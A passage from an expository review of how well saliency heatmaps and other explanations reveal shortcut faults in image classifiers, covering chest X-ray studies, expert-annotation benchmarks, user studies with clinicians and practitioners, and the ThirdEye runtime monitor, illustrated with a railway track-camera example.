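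They then added one condition at a time to X-rays without any findings and recorded the change in each classifier's predictions for all six conditions. In every classifier they tested, adding one condition changed the predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points. A rise of 20 points would take an X-ray from the middle of the ranking for a condition to the top 30%.

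Heatmaps served as a cross-check. When one classifier predicted a condition that had not been added, its heatmap highlighted the one that had been added. This fits the suspected shortcut, but a heatmap method that highlights any conspicuous change would give the same result.

The main difficulty is that RoentMod often enlarged the heart when the requested edit was a different condition. This happened in 35–50% of images for most conditions and in 92% for fluid in the lungs, so a classifier that predicted an enlarged heart in an edited image would often have been right. Some conditions also occur together in real patients, so a modest rise in the prediction for one can be reasonable when the other is added. An engineer using this kind of tool should also test images that have passed through the editor with no requested change, to see whether editing alone affects the predictions.

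Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its AUROC was 3–19% higher in internal tests than that of a classifier trained on real X-rays from the same source, and 1–11% higher for five of the six conditions in external tests. It mostly did not respond to the wrong condition, but it tended to underestimate one condition when another was present. They attribute the underestimation to the edited training images, each of which had only one added condition.

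For camera 7, copying and pasting the caption would take less work and be easier to check. A generative editor would be more useful for snow, fog or low sun, as long as people checked that it hadn't changed the track.

### Searching for the part of the network that reads the label

A heatmap shows where a cue may be in the image, but not which part of the network processes it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for attention heads that respond to the text stamped on chest X-rays. They examined all 144 heads of a vision transformer and found one, labelled L8H10, that concentrated on a single patch far more than any other head did.

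On 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays (62%), this head gave the upper left corner at least twice as much attention as the centre of the image. To check whether the text was responsible, the researchers replaced the corner with texture from its surroundings. Attention to the corner then fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by half in the 123 affected images and stayed the same in the others. L8H10 behaved the same way on 79% of 200 NIH X-rays. The researchers also found similar heads in two other transformers.

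They then switched the head off in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. If the text had been influencing the diagnosis through this head, switching it off should have changed the diagnosis more often for the affected images than for the others. But the diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspicious heads together changed it for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

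Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network spreads the information from the text across many heads, so removing a few heads makes no difference. The results are equally compatible with a network that processes the text but doesn't use it for the diagnosis. A more direct test would be to erase the text and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Another reason for doubt is that the suspicious pattern appeared in what was, in effect, a clean model. The transformer in which the researchers found L8H10 had been trained only on everyday photographs, so the head couldn't have learned a link between hospital text and disease. It may simply respond to high contrast in a corner. After the researchers trained the whole network on X-rays, the number of affected images rose from 123 to 125, which is too small a change to suggest that training had strengthened a shortcut.

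### Why successful cases don't give a success rate

Suppose 100 teams each have a classifier with a hidden fault, and all of them inspect heatmaps. Ten find the fault and publish it. The other 90 don't know anything is wrong, so they report nothing. The published record would look the same if only ten teams had faulty classifiers and all ten found the fault, but the sensitivity of heatmaps would then be 100% instead of 10%.

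False alarms are also missing from the published case reports. A team that erases a highlighted corner of an image and finds no effect on the classifier's output has little reason to publish the result. Teams also rarely compute the same heatmaps for a clean model, especially when the first heatmaps match what they already suspected.

The confirmed cases have a further bias, which appears when they are sorted by how the fault came to light.

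| Case | First clue | Confirmation | Where a correct heatmap should point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | Heatmaps | Cutting out and pasting the tag | The tag |
| Aeroplanes | Clustered heatmaps | Changing the padding | The padded border |
| Everyday objects | Heatmaps and crowd workers | Adding noise to the regions | The spurious regions |
| Pneumonia | Performance at different hospitals | Changing the pneumonia rates | Unclear, as most of the image identifies the hospital |
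| Hip fractures | Performance on matched X-rays | The same matching | Unknown |

Heatmaps helped researchers find the three cases that have a clear answer. Validating only on these cases would favour heatmaps, because the test set would exclude faults that heatmaps couldn't reveal. The other two cases avoid this bias, but nobody can say exactly what a correct heatmap should look like for them.

A railway could collect better cases from its own records. Engineers could look for cameras with unusual error rates, narrow down the cause by pasting and erasing features in the images, and compute heatmaps only after they had found it. They would then know the cue's location in each case without relying on a heatmap, and could use cameras with ordinary error rates as controls.

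## Comparing heatmaps with regions marked by experts

Cases with an established cause are scarce, so many researchers use expert annotations, which are easier to collect. An expert outlines the object or disease in each image, and the researchers check whether the heatmap falls inside the outline. This measures plausibility (whether the heatmap matches what an expert would point to) rather than faithfulness (whether it shows what the classifier relied on).

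### Overlap and the pointing game

The usual overlap score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G* ∪ *S*|,

where *G* is the set of pixels inside the expert's outline and *S* is the set that the heatmap highlights. A heatmap has a value at every pixel, so the engineer has to choose a cut-off for "highlighted".

Suppose an inspector divides a picture of the track into small squares and marks a rock that covers 20 of them. The heatmap highlights 30 squares, 10 of which are on the rock. The union contains 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 squares, so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25. If the engineer lowers the cut-off until the heatmap highlights 60 squares, including all 20 on the rock, the IoU rises to 20/60 = 0.33, even though the underlying heatmap is the same and two thirds of the highlighted area is still off the rock.

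*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) therefore reports two further scores. One is the share of the outlined area that the heatmap highlights, which rises from 0.5 to 1 in this example. The other is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the outline, which stays at 0.33.

The pointing game needs no cut-off. It counts a hit if the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside the expert's outline, and the score is the share of images with a hit. But it ignores every other pixel, so a map with a value of 0.90 on the rock and 0.89 on the caption still scores a hit.

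### Heatmaps and radiologists on chest X-rays

The best-known comparison is CheXlocalize, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. They tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, on three types of convolutional network. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the reference outlines for ten conditions. Three other radiologists marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark, since experts disagree about where a finding begins and ends.

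Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the reference outlines was 24% worse than the radiologists'. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the heatmaps "consistently underperformed". The pointing-game results vary more. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) lists them by condition, along with the hit rate for squares picked at random from a grid. The table shows eight of the conditions.

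| Condition | Images | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 175 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 16.0% |
| Enlarged central chest (cardiomediastinum) | 297 | 95.7% | 81.8% | 20.2% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 35 | 51.0% | 73.8% | 10.4% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 120 | 71.8% | 50.7% | 8.6% |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 177 | 87.0% | 50.1% | 9.5% |
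| Airspace opacity | 309 | 55.9% | 49.8% | 8.6% |
| Collapsed lung | 10 | 100.0% | 39.2% | 7.5% |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 85.0% | 29.0% | 8.9% |

Grad-CAM came close to the radiologists on enlarged hearts and did better than them on consolidation, but did much worse on collapsed lungs and lesions. The results for collapsed lungs and lesions come from very few images. On consolidation, the radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline only half the time, so the outline is an unreliable standard for that condition.

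Ridley reports that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would explain much of this. If each cell is 32 pixels wide and a lesion is 16 pixels wide, a map that highlights only the correct cell has an IoU of just 256/1,024 = 0.25. *CLARiTy* (2025) adds that Grad-CAM's large, regular blobs lose precision when a finding is irregular or appears in several places. Finer layers can help. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026), combining layers of different resolution raised the pointing-game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest targets but only 1 point for the largest.

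Newer networks haven't closed the gap between heatmaps and radiologists. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two networks on 520 CheXlocalize findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. A newer method, *DD-CAM* (2026), searches for a minimal set of feature maps that preserves the network's decision. On another collection of chest X-rays, its IoU was 0.263, 4.4 times Grad-CAM's, but more than two thirds of the area it highlighted lay outside the regions radiologists had marked.

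### Guesses that ignore the image

Random squares are a weak baseline because many findings tend to appear in the same place from one image to the next. Gosai and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, to pick the grid square where each condition was most prominent. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 kept choosing central squares and scored 89.1%, almost as high as Grad-CAM. A heatmap that always peaked in the middle of the chest would also do well on this condition.

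Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used a better standard. They averaged all the regions that experts had marked in the training and validation images, and used the average as the guess for every test image. They compared this guess with eight heatmap methods and with networks trained to locate the disease. They scored each by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the results from all possible cut-offs and is 1 for a perfect result.

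| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over whole regions of the image, was the only heatmap method that clearly beat the average map. But it failed the weight randomisation test on both diseases. Its maps from trained and random networks were more alike than its maps of two different X-rays. XRAI matched the experts better with a trained network than with a random one, so the weights had some effect, but part of its success may come from regions that follow the anatomy whatever the network has learned. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients matched the experts' boxes better with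 random weights than with trained ones.

Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease if the user wants to know where it is. On a railway, a similar network could show a dispatcher where the rock is, but it wouldn't explain why the existing classifier raised an alarm.

### Asking an expert whether the map is good enough

Outlining every lesion in a three-dimensional scan takes a long time, so some researchers ask an expert to judge the heatmaps instead. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, gave a radiologist 150 maps from each of two networks, covering breast, lung and knee scans. The radiologist did not know which network each map came from. Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network highlighted the right slice of the scan in 37 of 150 cases and the core of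 the lesion in none. Attention maps from a transformer highlighted the right slice in 136 cases and the core in 57.

The study changed the network and the explanation method together, so the difference could come from either. On knee scans, the conventional network had an AUROC of only 0.69, and none of its 50 maps highlighted the right slice. A network this poor at detecting a torn meniscus may not produce maps that locate one. Poor detection is a less convincing reason for the difference on breast scans, where the conventional network's AUROC was 0.91 and the transformer's was 0.94. The conventional network's maps highlighted the right slice in 23 of 50 cases, compared with 40 for the transformer's.

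The explainability failure ratio turns such judgements into a single figure. A failure is a case where the classification is right but the heatmap or box doesn't adequately explain it. In a test of two programs that detect consolidation on chest X-rays, the program with the lower ratio also had lower sensitivity, so it missed more of the disease.

Suppose one track monitor detects 90 of 100 rocks, and inspectors reject 18 of its 90 heatmaps, a ratio of 20%. Another detects only the 60 most obvious rocks, and inspectors reject 6 of its 60 heatmaps, or 10%. The second monitor looks better only because the ratio leaves out the 40 rocks it missed. A railway that used this ratio would have to also report how many rocks were missed.

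### Right and wrong predictions, on and off the region

The meaning of a heatmap's position depends on whether the prediction was correct. Boggust and colleagues sorted images by heatmap position and prediction correctness, and their cases suggest several interpretations of each combination.

| | Heatmap on the marked region | Heatmap off the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | The network used the object, or the method outlines objects whatever the network uses | The network used a shortcut or helpful context, or the map is wrong, or the outline is too narrow |
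| **Wrong prediction** | The network responded to the object but confused it with something else, or the label is wrong | The network responded to another object or the background, or the map is wrong |

In one example, a network correctly recognised an electric locomotive, but the heatmap marked the rails around it. Rails are good evidence for a locomotive in most photographs, but they wouldn't help the network recognise one on the back of a lorry. In another example, the heatmap marked a truck clearing snow, but the network classified it as a pickup instead of a snowplough. Training on more pictures of snowploughs might fix that error, whereas a network that predicts "arctic fox" because of snow in the background needs pictures of other animals in snow.

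The table applies only when there is an object to outline, and an image of clear track that causes a false alarm contains no rock. Chapagai and colleagues had the same problem when their networks predicted diseases that patients did not have, so they used the whole chest as the region. They divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills half the image and gets 80% of the attribution, the ratio is 1.6.

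For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and mistaken reports. At the two American sites, a correct report had a higher ratio than a mistaken one in slightly less than half of all pairs, which is no better than chance. In Vietnam the figure was 62%, but much of that difference probably came from the mix of diseases there. Some "mistaken" reports at the training hospital may have been right, because software had extracted the labels from written reports. Still, an inspector who accepted every map that fell on the chest would have accepted most of the errors.

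### Missed detections

When a classifier misses a rock, an engineer can generate two heatmaps. The "clear" map shows what supported the decision that the track was clear. The "obstructed" map shows any evidence of an obstruction, even though it wasn't enough to trigger an alarm. The outline of the rock is a suitable reference only for the "obstructed" map, because a "clear" map that avoids the rock may still be faithful.

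Suppose the system raises an alarm when a total exceeds 0, and each region of the picture adds to or subtracts from that total. At camera 12, the rock adds 2 and the surrounding ballast subtracts 3, so the total is −1 and there is no alarm. If the software displays only positive values, the "obstructed" map marks the rock and the "clear" map marks the ballast. The network responded to the rock but the ballast outweighed it, so the engineer should look at the ballast or the threshold. If the rock had contributed 0, neither map would mark it, and the railway would probably need more pictures of such rocks or a higher resolution.

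Software often scales the colours of each heatmap to that map's own maximum, which can hide how weak the evidence was. A faint response to a missed rock can then look as bright as the response behind a confident alarm. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) recommends using the same colour scale for a whole set of images.

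In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM's hit rate for the convolutional network on CheXlocalize was 0.687 for diseases the network detected and 0.541 for all marked diseases, so the rate must have been lower for diseases it missed. This agrees with Saporta and colleagues, who found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. But for the transformer, the hit rate was only 0.151 for detected diseases and 0.368 for all marked diseases, so the maps were more likely to locate a disease the transformer had missed than one it had detected. This result is hard to interpret because Grad-CAM suits that transformer poorly, but the difference is a good reason to report detected and missed cases separately.

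### What the expert's region can establish

Checking a heatmap against an expert's region assumes that the classifier should have used that region and that it did. In their study of grain inspection, Tětková and colleagues found that it can be hard to decide even which region the classifier should have used. Grain infected with pink fusarium, a fungus, may look unhealthy all over, and inspectors sometimes judge a grain by comparing it with others from the same pile. For barley that has lost some of its husk, the annotator could reasonably mark either the bare patch or its edge. The study used only images that its single annotator found easy to mark, so it left out the cases where the right region was most doubtful.

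The more serious problem is the assumption that the classifier used the region the expert marked. A network may use a chest drain as a shortcut for identifying a collapsed lung, and Arun and colleagues point out that much of the drain can lie outside the marked region. Signs that a patient was in hospital, such as the use of a portable scanner, may have no location in the image.

A classifier might use only the caption in 100 pictures from camera 7 that each contain a rock and the caption. A heatmap method that marks the caption every time would score 0% in the pointing game, because the expert outlined the rocks. A method that marks the most conspicuous object, whatever the classifier uses, would mark the rock every time and score 100%. Scoring against the expert's outlines would therefore rank the useless method above the faithful one.

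Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, make this objection to CheXlocalize, arguing that a low score may show that the classifier is poor at locating disease rather than that Grad-CAM is a poor explanation. They propose treating the score as a test of the classifier and the explanation method together, since an operator would use them together. They also show that further training can move a network's heatmaps onto or away from the marked regions while its predictions stay about as accurate.

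As a joint test of the classifier and the heatmap method, the comparison works in one of the two cases at camera 7. With the faithful method, the score of 0 correctly indicates that something is wrong, but the engineer can't tell from it whether to repair the classifier or replace the heatmap software. With the other method, the faulty classifier gets a perfect score. A low score is therefore worth investigating, but a high score is reassuring only if other tests have shown that the heatmaps reflect what the classifier uses. Even a miss is weak evidence of a fault when it comes from a single image, because Grad-CAM missed about 40% of the time on average in CheXlocalize.

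Once pasting and erasing have shown that the caption alone causes certain alarms, the engineer can draw a second outline around the caption in those pictures and score the heatmaps against that too. A heatmap method that scores well against the rock's outline but badly against the caption's would reassure an inspector about a classifier the engineer already knows is faulty.

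## Studies of people who use explanations to find faults

An inspector may overlook a fault that a heatmap marks clearly, or may notice one without a heatmap because the predictions look strange. To test whether explanations help, researchers have to give people a model with a known fault and compare how often people find it with and without an explanation.

They also need a sound model. Suppose a railway asks four groups of inspectors whether to approve a track monitor, and these shares vote to reject it:

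| | Monitor relies on the caption | Monitor is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with heatmaps | 60% | 35% |
| Inspectors without heatmaps | 40% | 15% |

The heatmaps raise rejections of the faulty monitor by 20 percentage points, but they raise rejections of the sound one by just as much. The inspectors have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. The railway would also need about 95 inspectors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the rejection rate from 40% to 60%.

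Many developers never test their explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies and found that 193 had validated their explanations in some way. Of those, 104 relied on experts or users, who may have judged only whether the explanations were plausible.

### Approving or rejecting a model

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

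| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on a spurious cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, but they overwhelmingly based that decision on its predictions. Most participants said that the heatmap for the model that relied on a spurious cue did not highlight what they had expected, yet some of them still recommended that model. The study had no group that saw only predictions, so the results don't show how much of the drop from 4 to 2 came from the heatmaps.

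Adebayo and colleagues added such a group in 2022. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings:

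| What participants saw | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No uninformed group rejected the faulty model. Among the informed groups, only the one with concept scores did.

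Among uninformed people, all three kinds of explanation still lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 (approval) to 3 (indecision), and the differences from the control group were statistically significant. That drop might be enough to delay a launch but not to stop it. Training images also lowered the sound model's median to 3, so they did not help participants tell the two models apart. With heatmaps or concept scores, the sound model's median stayed at 4.

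The advantage of concept scores is also smaller than it first appears. Informed people with concept scores rated both the sound and the faulty model one point lower than informed people with heatmaps did, so the gap between the models was one point in both groups. Whole-number medians also hide a lot of detail. In the 2022 study a median of 2 counted as a rejection, but in the 2020 study the researchers wrote that people with medians of 2 had not convincingly rejected the model with the spurious cue.

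The only rejection came from people warned about spurious cues, and an engineer warned about the caption could test for it directly.

Other large comparisons from those years were also discouraging. In a 2021 study cited by Adebayo and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. In 2022, the HIVE study found that explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions. Colin and colleagues scored usefulness by comparing people with and without explanations, and found that the benefit of heatmaps varied widely between tasks.

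Faithful explanations may not be enough for people to find a model's faults either. In 2018, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people simple linear models of house prices, with the exact weight of every feature. The participants still had trouble spotting the models' mistakes.

### Practitioners searching for bugs

Engineers can usually explore a model themselves instead of judging a few prepared examples. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour with a classifier for ten species of bird. According to the brief, an intern had built the classifier and left, and the company wanted to know whether it was ready for use.

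The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, but some test pictures did not. The classifier also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which worked on the test pictures because they showed water too. The practitioners had SmoothGrad heatmaps, a table of which species the model confused, and a search tool. They also had lists of the features associated with each species, which software had compiled from crowd workers' descriptions of the heatmaps.

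Practitioners earned one point for finding a fault and proposing a sensible remedy, or half a point for finding the fault alone. The average score was 3.5 and the best was 7. No group worked without the explanations, so the scores have no baseline. The interviewers raised four particular failures with the practitioners, so the scores include some prompted discoveries.

The faults that people missed are more informative. Most practitioners started with the species that the model confused. Unless an interviewer prompted them, they rarely considered that the model might have used the wrong feature to reach a correct answer, so faults like the water behind the mergansers were easy to miss. The caption at camera 7 would be just as easy to miss, because the model makes few errors on the archive images and an engineer who opened heatmaps only for errors would see few of them.

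Some practitioners did find such faults by chance, because the software displayed correct predictions next to the errors they were investigating. Others wrongly assumed from that display that the heatmaps of correct predictions must show relevant features, and dismissed whatever the heatmaps of wrong predictions marked. One participant decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour for most species, then found more images that seemed to support this and did not look for other bugs.

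Experience with image models generally helped, but three of the most experienced practitioners found fewer than two bugs. They did not think examining a model's features was the right way to debug it.

### Clinicians with a biased or inaccurate model

People who use a classifier at work have to decide on each case, usually without time to investigate the model. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect such users from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause.

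According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians saw two cases without AI, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a reasonably accurate model and three used a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw heatmaps with the predictions.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap gave a visible clue to this fault by marking signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

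The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | 2.3 (before rounding) |

Heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model. The 95% interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so they may have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the loss. They helped only slightly more with the biased model than with the accurate one, which gives little reason to think that clinicians used them to recognise the bias.

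The study recorded clinicians' diagnoses but did not ask them whether the model was faulty. Some may have distrusted the model and still reached the wrong diagnosis, since clinicians were wrong about a quarter of the time without it.

Heatmaps had a worse result in a study with a less accurate model. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 40 radiographers and 54 students with a program that looks for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The program had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study. Each participant judged three examinations, first without AI feedback, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the program's diagnosis and its confidence.

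| | Images alone | With heatmap | With diagnosis as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Program wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmaps did not help people resist the program's errors. When the program was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points over the whole sequence, compared with 4.3 points for qualified radiographers. On examinations that showed an abnormality, the heatmap lowered participants' accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

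This is a hard test of heatmaps because participants saw each one before they knew the program's conclusion, so they could not check the conclusion against it. No separate group judged the images twice without a heatmap, so some of the changes may come from looking a second time. The answers in the last column concerned whole examinations instead of single images. Only three of the 94 participants used a diagnostic workstation, and 40 used a phone. Nobody had established why the program made its errors, so the study measured whether people accept wrong answers but could not measure whether they can find the cause.

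### Concept pictures and evidence cards

With a heatmap alone, people have to guess what a model recognised in the highlighted area. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested an alternative with railway scenes. Thirty-three novices rated a simulated AI that classified pictures of people near tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with a heatmap and five snippets from other pictures, which supposedly showed what the AI had recognised there. Müller chose all the snippets by hand.

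The table shows how the snippets could relate to a picture of a person walking on the tracks. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, are averages over six kinds of scene.

| Snippets | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise match | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks in every snippet | 56.6 |
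| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants paid close attention to where people were relative to the tracks. But they rated an AI that seemed to have learned the general idea of being on the tracks no higher than one that consistently mistook walking for standing. A safety engineer would care about that difference, because the first AI seems more likely to recognise somebody who has fallen onto the rails.

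More encouragingly, even novices marked down an answer they agreed with when the reason for it was obviously wrong. When participants agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous, their average rating was 90.8 if the snippets matched precisely and 44.3 if they were irrelevant. The second rating is almost as low as the 40.7 they gave when the snippets matched but they thought "dangerous" was the wrong answer. An inspector who saw five snippets of captions next to a correct alarm from camera 7 might also mark it down.

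However, Müller's snippets were deliberately clear, whereas a real concept method would first have to separate the caption from the ballast behind it. The study also had no group without explanations. Train drivers might give different ratings, since they pay more attention than novices to people's actions and body language.

An explanation might also help by making people look at the image again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The participants received AI advice that was wrong on six of the X-rays. Half of them could open a card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there.

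When the advice was wrong, participants with cards looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray, rather than simply accepting more of the advice. But the researchers had written the advice beforehand and the cards contained no heatmap, so the experiment tested the design of the display, not an explanation of a model. On the railway, a similar card might prompt a dispatcher to check the left rail for a solid object. Checking could reveal a false alarm at camera 7, but the dispatcher still wouldn't know that the caption had caused it.

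### Differences in design

The studies differ in ways that affect how much they reveal about finding faults.

| Study | Participants | Knew of a suspected cue? | Comparison without explanations? | Sound models or right answers too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | 54 people acting as quality testers | No | No | Yes |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | 200 people, half with experience of training models | One group did | Yes | Yes |
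| Balayn and colleagues | 18 machine learning practitioners | No, but interviewers gave hints | No | One faulty model, with right and wrong answers |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | No | Only the same people's earlier answers | One model, with right and wrong answers |
| Müller | 33 novices | No | No | Simulated right and wrong answers |
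| Han and colleagues | 56 people with clinical training | No | Yes | Simulated right and wrong advice |

Only the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues and the one by Jabbour and colleagues compared sound models with deliberately faulty ones and included a control group, so they deserve the most weight. In both studies, people who had not been told about the fault could not reliably catch it with heatmaps.

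A clinician who sees three cases from a biased model has little chance to notice a pattern, whereas a railway engineer can look through hundreds of alarms and may see that the explanations keep highlighting the same corner of the image. The practitioners in the bird study could search a whole image collection, and many found faults, but the study had no control group. None of these studies combined experienced engineers, a full set of images, a sound model and a control group.

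### Reported benefits

Some studies report clear gains from heatmaps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to one, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Familiarity with the images from the first reading could explain part of both gains.

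The heatmaps also located tumours well, with a pointing-game score of 0.91. A radiologist could use them as a second opinion on where to look, which is valuable when the model is right. The experiment did not test whether radiologists would notice if the model relied on something other than the tumour.

Researchers can separate the benefit of a heatmap from that of the AI's prediction by adding them one at a time. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies involving clinicians, including one with 35 neurosurgeons. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The heatmap accounted for 0.8 of the 6 points gained, and its contribution was not statistically significant.

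Across the review, heatmaps improved clinicians' opinion of a system more often than they improved clinicians' decisions. Explanations based on examples or concepts improved both in several studies, although Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile". Railway dispatchers might therefore say in a survey that they like the heatmaps, even if the heatmaps don't help them recognise false alarms caused by the caption.

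## Explanations used as alarms while the system runs

A dispatcher with twenty cameras can't study a heatmap for every image. Software could reduce each heatmap to a number and raise an alarm about the classifier, rather than the track, when that number leaves its usual range.

### ThirdEye, step by step

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built what they believe was the first alarm of this kind for a self-driving car. It watched DAVE-2, a convolutional network that takes a picture of the road and returns a steering angle between −25° and +25°. DAVE-2 is not a classifier. It returns a single number with no confidence score, so any substitute for one would be useful. ThirdEye works in five steps:

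1. Compute a SmoothGrad heatmap for each image from normal driving, averaging 20 noisy copies.
2. Reduce the heatmap to one score. ThirdEye offers three: the average over all pixels, the average change since the previous heatmap, or the error that an autoencoder makes in reproducing the heatmap. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input (here to two numbers) and rebuilds it, and it does worse on inputs unlike those it trained on.
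3. Collect the scores in short windows of time and keep the highest or the mean score of each window.
4. Fit a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities, to the scores from normal driving. Set the threshold γ at its 95th percentile, so that about 5% of normal windows exceed it.
5. On the road, repeat the first three steps and raise an alarm whenever a window's score is above γ.

The procedure needs no examples of failures, which suits railways because they have so few.

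DAVE-2, trained only in sunshine, drove 51 laps in a driving simulator in rain, snow, fog or darkness. Deliberately damaged versions, trained for instance with wrong labels, drove another 20 laps in sunshine. The car left the road 349 times, about two thirds of the time with a damaged network. For each failure, the researchers checked whether ThirdEye had raised an alarm one, two or three seconds earlier. They considered three seconds enough to avoid leaving the road at 30 miles per hour.

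When the monitor used the highest change score in each window, recall (sensitivity) was 99% and precision (the share of alarms that are real) was 44%. Recall was 100% with one second of warning and 98% with three. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder directly to the camera images, had 86% recall and 31% precision.

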